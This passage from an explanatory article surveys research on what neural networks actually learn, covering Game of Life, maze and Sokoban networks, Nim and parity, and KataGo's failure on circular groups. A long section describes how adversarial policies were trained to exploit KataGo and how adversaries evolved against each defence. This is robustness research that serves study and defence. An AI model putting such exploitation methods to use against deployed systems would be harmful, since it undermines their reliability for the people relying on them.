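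A one-layer LSTM and a network designed for counting crossings did much worse, even on their own training images. Both architectures could represent an exact solution, but gradient descent failed to find it. The dilated network's failure was harder to notice because its held-out score was nearly perfect until the researchers changed the family of curves.

The same recurrent networks learned a much more general rule when trained on smaller images. The researchers generated a fourth family of curves by random walk, in seven sizes from 8×8 to 42×42, and tested the networks on the original 42×42 images from the other three families. The two-layer LSTM labelled at least 80% of the images in every family perfectly after training on 18×18 images, but less than 40% on Spiral and Digs after training on large images. A simpler recurrent network also reached 80%, and did best with 14×14 training images.

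Small images help because colouring them takes fewer steps. During training, the gradient passes back through every step and becomes less useful as the number of steps grows. When the researchers increased the number of training steps, both networks stopped generalising. In the successful LSTM, the outside region spread inwards from the border and stopped at the curve, as in the colouring method. The LSTM still mislabelled some images, and running it for longer did not correct them.

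### A local rule that training rarely finds

Conway's Game of Life is a useful comparison because a network can compute each cell's next state from the 3×3 patch around it. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, worked out by hand a set of weights that applies this rule. Let *n* be the number of live neighbours and *c* the cell's current state, 1 or 0. Two 3×3 filters compute

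*f*₁ = max(0, *n* + 0.1*c* − 3)

*f*₂ = max(0, *n* + *c* − 2)

and the next layer computes max(0, *f*₂ − 10*f*₁). For a live cell with three live neighbours, *f*₁ is 0.1 and *f*₂ is 2, so the result is 1 and the cell survives. With four live neighbours, *f*₁ is 1.1 and *f*₂ is 3, so the total is negative and the cell dies. Including a final layer that pushes the output towards 0 or 1, the network has 25 weights. Predicting several steps ahead takes 23 more weights for each additional step.

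Of 64 networks of this minimal size, each trained from random starting weights on a million random 32×32 boards, only three learned the rule. None succeeded when the task was to predict two or more steps ahead. With three times as many filters, more than half of the networks learned to predict one step, and with four times as many, more than half learned to predict two. For three to five steps, even 24 times as many filters was not enough for consistent success.

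Success also depended heavily on the starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon reversed the sign of one randomly chosen weight in a set of starting weights that had led to a solution, training failed about 20% of the time. They relate this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network learns because it contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. A minimal network has no spare subnetworks, so its own starting weights have to be lucky.

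The choice of training boards mattered too. When 35% of the cells on the training boards were alive, 14% of minimal networks succeeded, about twice as many as at 40% and three times as many as at 30%. Springer and Kenyon suggest that boards near this density contain more of the cases that define the rule, such as cells with exactly three live neighbours. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), which also studies minimal networks, found that a single well-chosen board could be enough to learn the rule. According to *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), using a different activation function, which is applied to each unit's total, also makes the task much easier.

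Some of the failed networks predicted that every cell would die. The failed networks' predictions were obviously poor, and they weren't using a hidden shortcut. Networks for Go are also far from minimal, so they may not have this problem. But the experiment shows that being able to build a solution by hand is weak evidence that training will find one, even when the rule is entirely local.

### Using one step many times

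Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, compared recurrent and ordinary convolutional networks on mazes. Each layer in the ordinary networks had its own weights, while the recurrent networks applied one block of four layers repeatedly, feeding its output back in as input. Their layers were otherwise the same. They trained both kinds of network on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels to mark the shortest path from start to goal, then tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13. A maze counted as solved only if the network marked exactly the right pixels.

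On new 9×9 mazes, both kinds scored above 97%. On the larger mazes, the recurrent networks did better at every depth:

| Layers applied | Recurrent | Ordinary |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 28 | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 36 | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

These differences are modest. A recurrent network's greater advantage is that it can run for longer after training. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes, and with five more repetitions at test time they solved over 70%.

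More repetitions also widen the receptive field, which might explain the improvement. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, in which a network takes a string of 0s and 1s and outputs, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After training on 32-digit strings, recurrent networks that ran for extra steps solved over 90% of longer test strings. Ordinary networks with an equally wide receptive field did much worse, and even those with 132 to 528 layers solved at most 53% of 40-digit strings.

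In an ordinary network, a late layer may be needed only to trace unusually long chains, so it gets little training in that task. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, so the step that passes a mark from the second stone to the third also passes it from the 150th to the 151st. Short chains can therefore train the network to trace long ones. Sharing weights also makes it harder to represent rules that work only at a particular depth. Recurrence is thus an inductive bias towards rules that work one small step at a time.

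A step that works at first may stop working when the network repeats it more times. In the early maze networks, accuracy often collapsed after too many repetitions. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, and they made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the network the original maze again at every repetition, so errors that build up in its activations can't erase the problem. The second runs the network for a random number of repetitions during training, then trains it to reach the solution from the resulting state. This discourages it from learning a step that works only at, say, the fifth repetition.

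With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. With recall alone they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 pixels, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze after 20,000 repetitions, equivalent to about 100,000 layers.

To check that the network was working from the maze it was given, Bansal and colleagues replaced its activations after 50 repetitions. When they set the activations to zero, the network solved the maze again from scratch. When they used activations from a different maze instead, it returned to the solution of the original maze.

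### Mazes with loops

These tests mainly changed the size of the mazes, and the same kind of generator produced both the small and the larger ones. Every maze was free of loops, so only one path led from start to goal, and every start was a dead end. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied these two properties when testing the network that Bansal and colleagues had trained.

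With enough repetitions, the network solved every loop-free maze tested, up to 99×99, when the start was a dead end. When the start could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72%. Adding loops also reduced accuracy sharply, and more repetitions did not help.

The network's mistakes on mazes with loops suggested that it had learned dead-end filling. This simple method solves a maze by repeatedly blocking every square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the goal, until none are left to block. Only the path remains in a maze without loops, but any loops remain too, because none of their squares is a dead end. On about 143,000 mazes with and without loops, the network's output matched the result of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including in cases where that result was wrong.

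Dead-end filling is a shortcut if the intended rule is to find the shortest path in any maze, because it relies on the absence of loops. It works one local step at a time and can solve mazes of any size, so neither recurrence nor a test on larger mazes would rule it out. As in the theorem about connectedness, the local method works only when there are no holes. The network did not follow the method exactly, however, because dead-end filling doesn't require the start to be a dead end.

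Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes that included some loops. This more varied data removed one shortcut, and even a very small number of loops greatly improved overall accuracy. But the networks became worse at generalising to larger mazes, so they had not learned a fully general rule. The researchers could not match the networks' behaviour to any known algorithm.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

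Mazes have a single solution that a network can learn to draw. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares and can't pull them. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so a good player has to think several moves ahead.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies DRC, a convolutional recurrent network trained by reward to play Sokoban. The training was model-free, meaning the network was given no model of the game to search with. The paper first uses probes to look for concepts that a plan would need, then follows how plans form in the network's activations.

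A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also intervened on the plans. Changing the activations that represented a plan affected the agent's behaviour, which shows that the agent was using its plans to choose moves. The Hex probes could not show this. The agent began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to play better with extra computation. The way the plans formed closely resembled bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time.

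Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also found a plan that causally affected the network's moves. The plan predicted moves about 50 steps in advance, and became longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level. At the start of some levels, the agent walked in circles, which gave the network more time to compute before it had to push a box. The researchers showed that training had rewarded this behaviour. They also extended the network to puzzles much larger than those it had trained on.

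*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the mechanism to individual feature maps called path channels. Each represents a direction, and a high value at a square means the agent will push a box in that direction when the box is there. The filters between these maps encode how each push changes a box's position. By applying them repeatedly, the network extends a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target, while negative values mark obstacles.

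This is similar to colouring the outside of a curve, where a mark spreads one step at a time and stops at a barrier. The colouring method is provably correct for every closed curve, but there is no such proof for the Sokoban network. The researchers describe their reverse-engineering as partial, so the network may also use rules they have not identified.

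## Circular groups in Go

KataGo, one of the programs in the tests with added stones, learned through self-play and plays far better than any human, even with a fairly small tree search. Yet it loses most of its games to an opponent that human beginners can beat. It lets a large group of its own stones form a ring, fails to defend it, and loses the whole group at once.

The diagram shows a simplified version of the position just before the capture. X stands for KataGo's black stones and O for the opponent's white ones. The board continues on all sides.

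```
. O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X .
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
. O O O O O O O .
```

The 20 black stones form one closed group. Black can't capture the 13 white stones inside it, because they surround two separate empty points, called eyes. A black stone on either eye would have no liberty and would capture nothing, since White would still have the other eye. Outside the group, White has filled every adjacent point except the one at the right end of the fourth row. White plays there and captures all 20 stones.

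A human player can see the danger by counting the ring's liberties, and has many moves in which to respond. KataGo, however, typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

### An opponent trained against one program

The failure came to light through an adversary, a program trained to beat one particular opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained theirs much as AlphaZero was trained, but with three changes:

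- The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself.
- It learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
- When its tree search reaches a position where KataGo is to play, it takes the move from KataGo's policy head.

The adversary can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the network's weights. Its own network has six blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and starts from random weights. The adversary therefore trains first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as its win rate rises.

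The adversary can only make legal moves in a real game, unlike the experimenters who added meaningless stones to recorded positions. Wang and colleagues argue that added stones are unrealistic because they make the move history show KataGo choosing a poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves could make it resign.

The first adversary exploited a different weakness. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, most stones that are doomed but not yet captured stay on the board for scoring. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed before capturing them. With no search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value head estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three. A search of 32 visits was enough to protect it.

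Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary. This one learned the ring attack, which also worked against KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

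Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is stronger than the best human players above about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helps, though 50 games are too few to show a reliable difference between the last two rows.

Search probably helps so little because the same network guides it. If the value head rates the circular group as safe, ignoring the threat looks as good as defending against it until the search reaches the capture.

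Training the adversary took a lot of compute, about 2,220 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 running for a day), though this was only about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version that used 7.6% already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

The adversary beats KataGo without playing better Go in general. *Human games*, on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the adversary convincingly. The test is imperfect because the adversary chose its moves as if Wang would reply like KataGo. Still, KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. A single Elo rating for each player can't represent this circle. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

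### The same failure in other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other programs that learned through self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, although both programs used enough search to play above human level. These win rates are low, but the adversary loses to novices and should never beat programs this strong. It was also at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

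People can also use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that another person ran on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

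These wins show that more than one set of weights has the weakness. They also show that the attack is a general strategy, since a person could learn it and adapt it to an unfamiliar opponent.

### Counting the same liberty twice

Wu proposed an explanation in 2023, commenting as "polytope" on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each 3×3 filter passes information only between neighbouring points. A simple way to count a group's liberties is therefore for each stone to receive a running total from one side, add its own liberties, and pass the result to the other side:

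total passed on = total received + liberties of this stone

Each stone does this in both directions. It then adds its own liberties to the totals it has received from either side. In an open chain, nothing arrives from beyond the ends, so the method counts each stone's liberties once. (An empty point next to two stones needs a correction, which Wu includes in a fuller version.)

A ring has no ends, so the totals keep circulating. After *t* layers, each stone's total includes its own liberties and those of *t* stones in each direction, or 2*t* + 1 stones in all. The ring in the diagram has only 20 stones. After 40 layers, each total covers 81 stones, counting repeats, so it includes the single remaining liberty at least four times. A group that White can capture on the next move then appears to have at least four liberties.

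Stopping after nine layers would avoid double counting on this ring, because the calculation would cover only 19 stones. But it would miss any liberty more than nine stones away in a long chain. A correct method for both cases has to track which points it has already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity. Wu notes that programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a network of connections and forget to mark the places already visited, so that the code works on trees but fails on loops.

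The simple method would rarely make KataGo lose a game in training. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He adds, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, that a ring the method misjudges often survives anyway. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, but the network needs only a few layers to recognise them directly. Training therefore does little to make the network learn the harder method, much as rare exceptions did little to make the logistic regression stop using its cue.

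Wu said he was more than 70% confident that convolution and the scarcity of rings together were the main cause, even if the details were wrong. He did not claim to have found the counting method inside the network.

### Evidence for the explanation

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He opened the ring but kept the white group inside it surrounded, and the misjudgement disappeared. This held whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the white group inside. The edits answer an objection in the original post, that double counting can't fully explain the misjudgements because KataGo solves other problems involving liberties inside a group. KataGo handles those liberties well until the group around them closes into a ring.

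The edits show that the closed ring matters, but any method that fails on rings would produce the same result. If the network is double counting, totals circulate more often around a short ring, so the error should be larger for shorter rings, until they are small enough for the network to recognise directly. Testing rings of different lengths with the same number of liberties could therefore help distinguish double counting from other explanations.

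Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few feature maps differed strongly at layer 26. They then compared the original network with a version trained further on ring positions. On the closed ring, the two networks differed in largely the same feature maps.

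This suggests that those feature maps are involved in the failure, and that training on rings changes how they respond. It fits Wu's view that detecting a large ring takes many layers. But it doesn't show what the feature maps compute. They could be counting liberties, detecting the ring in some other way, or responding to a result computed elsewhere in the network.

### A network without convolution

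If convolution causes the failure, a strong program without it should judge rings correctly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, in which information doesn't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. They trained the new program only on games it played against itself. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate on the project's *Vision transformer* page that it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

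The transformer had the same weakness. With 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a ring adversary that had trained further against it. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11.

The failure therefore does not require convolution. Convolution could still make it more likely, or cause it in KataGo while something else causes it in the transformer. The successful attack on the transformer looked somewhat different, with small groups inside the ring and little open space on the board. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. His explanation could still be partly right, since a transformer can use information from the whole board but can still learn to add up liberties along a group if that is easier. Tseng and colleagues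 leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

There is some evidence that architecture affects the size of the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a ten-block convolutional network with a hybrid in which three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks. Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the hybrid in 23.9%.

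However, the adversary had trained against KataGo, not the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary, but it lost most of its games to a new one they trained. The hybrid may judge rings better, but its low loss rate doesn't show that it would withstand an attack designed for it.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. The project released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026, and in August it announced that self-play would switch to them. Its strongest rated network is now a transformer. The announcements describe gains in strength and efficiency but don't report tests on rings. Given the earlier transformer's losses, the new networks may still have the problem.

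### Why self-play is the remaining suspect

All the programs known to have this weakness probably share the same basic training method. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, now that convolution has been ruled out as a necessary one. A network that overestimates how safe rings are neither defends its own nor attacks its opponent's, so few self-play games end with the capture of a ring, and little in the training data corrects the error.

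In idealised versions of self-play, players eventually reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. This guarantee doesn't apply to a real training run, which explores only a tiny fraction of possible games.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues complicates this argument. Their two Go networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play, yet the convolutional one lost 70% of its games from ring positions. Those networks were small, and some of the losses may be due to generally weak play. Even so, the result suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the failure either.

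Large, vulnerable rings are rare in both human games and self-play games. This scarcity may be the more basic cause of the network's errors on circular groups, with self-play making it worse because the network's own mistakes influence which positions it trains on. A program that learns from human games trains on positions that people chose, so its mistakes don't influence them.

### Training on ring positions

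If networks misjudge circular groups because such groups are rare in the training data, adding more examples should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, adding positions that online players had found. Within about two months, Wu reported dramatic changes in how the network judged many of these positions.

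The defence stopped the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But each time researchers trained the adversary further against a defended network, it learned to win again with a modified ring. Wang and colleagues attacked the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues attacked the two later ones. The December figure for 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same work by the research organisation FAR AI.

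| Defended network | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows show that more than a year of training on rings did not remove the weakness. It is unclear from them whether the defence improved over time, because the researchers used a different adversary against each network.

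Tseng and colleagues then tried a more intensive defence. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so rings were no longer rare in its training data.

With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. Even at 65,536 visits, the final version lost 42% of its games to the last adversary, which took 26% as much compute to train. The researchers also trained an adversary that played no part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the final KataGo's compute. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

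A commenter in the LessWrong thread had predicted a different failure, in which the network might learn to avoid rings in one corner of the board, forget this once the adversary moved to another corner, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. In the experiment, each version of KataGo could usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, so forgetting was not the main problem. KataGo could not extend its defences to new rings.

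The new rings differed in size and location, and especially in the shape of the adversary's group inside. Tseng and colleagues consider these differences minor for a human player, who can defend against all the rings about equally well. They conclude that the network did not learn a concept of a ring general enough to cover these variations.

The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Wang and colleagues think that far more training of this kind might eventually make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks with less compute, so that KataGo can train on a wider variety, or replacing self-play with methods that train against many different opponents.

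### The gift attack

Another weakness besides rings survived the first defence. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. It learned what they call the gift attack and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture the single stone that took them, but that would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary arranges the position so that, without the recapture, one of its own dead groups comes back to life.

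KataGo's input includes a plane that marks the moves forbidden by this rule, so missing information can't explain the mistake. Tseng and colleagues point out that giving up the two stones would not help KataGo even if the rule didn't exist. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board* suggests that the damage comes too many moves ahead for the network to detect, and that the search doesn't explore the line far enough to find it. The attack works less well against larger searches than the ring attacks do, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

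### Is it a shortcut?

If Wu is right about the counting method, it fits the definition of a shortcut. It works on nearly all training games and on new games of the same kind. But it relies on the incidental fact that groups rarely close into large rings, and it fails when they do. The agreement bound implies that ordinary test games would hardly reveal the problem.

"Incomplete algorithm" would describe the failure on circular groups at least as well as "shortcut", because adding up liberties along a group is most of the correct calculation, whereas the signs of the hospital in the chest X-rays had nothing to do with the lungs. The closest parallel is the maze network that seemed to fill in dead ends, since both methods follow local steps that are reliable only when there are no loops.

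It is also possible that KataGo has no method for rings and its judgements are arbitrary because it has seen so few. The trained adversaries can't settle this because they target positions that KataGo overrates. In more informative tests by hand, Wu found that ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, another program trained in the same way, also badly misjudged ring positions. Independently trained networks would be less likely to make the same mistake if their judgements were arbitrary. However, Wu does not report how many positions he tried.

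The defended networks may have replaced one shortcut with a narrower one. After training on thousands of games with rings, they could defend the kinds they had seen, but minor changes to the stones inside still defeated them. That would be expected if they had learned to recognise particular shapes without learning to count a ring's liberties correctly. For the gift attack, nobody has identified a regularity that KataGo relies on, so the evidence is not yet enough to call the weakness a shortcut.

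## Parity: Nim and related games

KataGo's mistakes with circular groups are hard to measure because nobody can compute the best move in every Go position. In Nim, a short calculation gives the best move in any position, so researchers can check all of a network's answers. Nim is also unusual in that a rule that ignores even a small part of the position may be no better than guessing.

### The nim-sum

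Nim is a two-player game that starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess and Go are partisan games because each player has their own pieces.

To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 in each column where that count is odd and a 0 in each column where it is even. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

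```
 1     0 0 0 1
 3     0 0 1 1
 5     0 1 0 1
 5     0 1 0 1
 9     1 0 0 1
       -------
11     1 0 1 1
```

The player to move can force a win exactly when the nim-sum isn't zero, and the winning moves are those that make it zero. To do that here, the player has to flip the first, third and fourth binary digits of one heap. Flipping them in the heap of 9 turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the player removes seven counters. The same flips would make any other heap larger, so this is the only winning move.

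The method works because each move changes only one heap. If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes the parity of at least one column, so the nim-sum becomes nonzero. If the nim-sum is nonzero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. Flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns makes the nim-sum zero and the heap smaller, so the move is legal. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero every time will eventually leave the empty board and win.

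### Why part of a position gives no clue

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, meaning that it depends on whether a number of 1s is odd or even. Unlike most things a network learns, the parity of random bits can't be predicted better than chance from only some of them. Suppose the input is nine random bits and the label is whether most of them are 1s. A single bit predicts this label 64% of the time, and any eight bits predict it 86% of the time. If the label is instead the parity of the nine bits, any eight of them predict it only 50% of the time, because the ninth is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it flips the parity.

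A shortcut works because part of the input is usually enough to give the right answer. The parity of random bits can't be predicted from only some of them, so gradient descent has no partly correct solution to improve. In the XOR model, even the parity of two bits produced only a weak training signal at first. A network can still lower its training loss by memorising individual positions, but this doesn't help with new ones.

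Real Nim positions are not perfectly random, so partial cues remain. For example, if the heaps can hold at most 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, any position with 8 or 9 in the last heap is winning. Parity is also easier to learn with intermediate labels, which self-play does not provide. The recurrent networks that tracked odd and even counts along a string had a label at every digit, so each answer depended only on the previous answer and one new digit.

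### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games* (2022; journal version 2026), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three board sizes. They checked whether its policy head's top move was a known winning move, and whether its value head gave winning positions a positive value and losing positions a negative one.

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Elo rating during training | Value head correct |
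|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | rose quickly | 90% |
| the same and 11 | 46,080 | 60 | rose more slowly | over 60% |
| the same and 13 | 645,120 | 100 | levelled off after about 420 iterations | about 50% |

The policy head was much better than random on five heaps but almost indistinguishable from random on seven, although the training losses fell on all three boards. Zhou and Riis conclude that the seven-heap network memorised frequent positions without learning the rule. This is plausible, but a direct test would compare the network's accuracy on frequent and rare positions.

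The value head's 90% on five heaps is no better than it would score by rating every position as winning. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing, because for any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero. If the test positions were an even sample of all possible ones, rating every position as winning would score about 93% on six heaps and 94% on seven, so the networks' actual scores there may be much worse than this rule's.

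The labels may explain why the network did not learn even this. If each label gives the result for the player to move, as in AlphaZero, the labels alternate between wins and losses through every game. About half of the training labels are then losses, even though few possible positions are lost. The policy results are clearer evidence of failure because Zhou and Riis compared them with random moves.

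In the five-heap starting position, the network gave 97.9% probability to the winning move, which removes the whole heap of 9. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, however, it gave 97.4% to removing eight counters from the heap of 9, when the winning move removes seven. Search did not correct this. The reported percentages imply that the search tried the winning move only once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million.

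On the seven-heap starting board, the policy head rated all moves about equally and the value head rated every resulting position near zero. There are three winning moves: removing three counters from the heap of 9, seven from the heap of 11, or eleven from the heap of 13. (The paper mistakenly lists removing seven from the heap of 9.) After four million simulations, the moves in the heaps of 11 and 13 had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. An even split among all 49 moves would have given each 2%.

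Such failures can sustain themselves, because mistakes in self-play put wrong results into the training labels. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, parity was especially sensitive to such errors, and a modest rate of wrong labels reduced accuracy to chance on bit strings of moderate length.

### Two control experiments

To find out whether the network or the self-play method was at fault, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. Policy accuracy reached about 80%, roughly twice the network's. Self-play and search therefore produced useful targets on this board, and the network failed to fit them. But the five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, few enough for a program to visit most of them repeatedly. The experiment doesn't show that the targets were equally good on seven heaps, where the feedback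 problem is likely to be worse.

They also trained the network on a partisan version of Nim, in which one player may take only from the first, third and fifth heaps and the other only from the second and fourth. The best strategy is always to remove one counter, which leaves the player as many future turns as possible. The network learned this within ten training iterations. Its success makes a programming error less likely, but is weak evidence that parity was the obstacle in ordinary Nim, because the partisan game is also easier in other ways. A network can play it perfectly by removing one counter from any of its heaps, without comparing their sizes.

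Zhou and Riis say their results show a fundamental limitation of AlphaZero-style training. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis concludes more modestly that impressive performance doesn't prove a system has learned the underlying principle. The experiments support this conclusion better than the broader claim, because they cover one type of network and one main training set-up.

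### Would a convolutional network do better?

The Nim network was an LSTM, not a convolutional network. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one number at a time and carries a memory from step to step. Zhou and Riis encoded each heap in unary, with a 1 for every counter still present and a 0 for every counter removed, and put a −1 between heaps. A heap that started with five counters and has three left appears as 1 1 1 0 0. The network therefore had to compute the binary digits of the heap sizes as well as their parities.

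The argument about hidden bits is about the task itself, so it applies to convolutional networks too. Nim should be easier for an LSTM in one respect, because it could read the heaps in order and keep a running nim-sum in its memory. But long sequences are hard to train on, and Zhou and Riis found that adding LSTM layers often made training unstable. A convolutional network might avoid that problem, but Zhou and Riis did not test one on Nim.

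Their only evidence from a convolutional network is a few chess positions. In one, designed to imitate a small game of Nim, Leela Chess Zero's policy head gave 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value head evaluated both moves correctly, and the search found the right move almost immediately. A single position can't show whether parity caused the mistake.

The result carries over even less directly to Go. Zhou and Riis point out that part of a Go or chess board usually gives some indication of who is winning. These partial cues make networks for those games easier to train, but they also make shortcuts possible.

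### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it plays correctly in every position reachable by legal moves. They illustrate the difference with the board [2, 1, …, 1], which has one heap of two counters and many heaps of one.

Suppose there are 100 heaps of one counter and one heap of two. The nim-sum is 2, so the winning first move is to take both counters from the larger heap. Each later turn removes one heap, so neither player can change the result. A program that moves first can therefore win from this position by memorising one move.

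An expert also has to know what to do if the heap of two remains after players have taken some of the single counters. The winning move is to take both counters from the heap of two if an even number of single counters remains, and only one if an odd number remains. The expert therefore needs the parity of up to 100 bits. A champion that always removes the heap of two first never needs this parity, so self-play does little to teach it the rule.

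The Elo ratings in the Nim experiments don't show that a program is a champion, because it played only against its own earlier versions. KataGo is neither a champion nor an expert in this sense, since the ring adversary beats it from an empty board.

### Showing the previous position

Boards like [2, 1, …, 1] are also the basis of a proof in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024). The proof concerns networks with a fixed number of layers, and with weights and thresholds from a fixed, limited range, however large the board. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can simulate these networks, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits can't compute the parity of arbitrarily many bits without becoming impractically large.

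Suppose a Nim position has one heap of two counters and any number of other heaps that each hold one counter or none. The only winning move reduces the heap of two to one counter if the number of one-counter heaps is odd, and to none if it is even. A network that always found this move would therefore compute parity, so no network of the restricted kind can play all such positions correctly.

This restriction does not apply to ordinary networks, and some networks with a fixed number of layers can compute parity. Riis therefore does not claim that the theorem explains the failures in self-play. But the theorem does suggest making the task easier by giving the network information that leaves it less to calculate.

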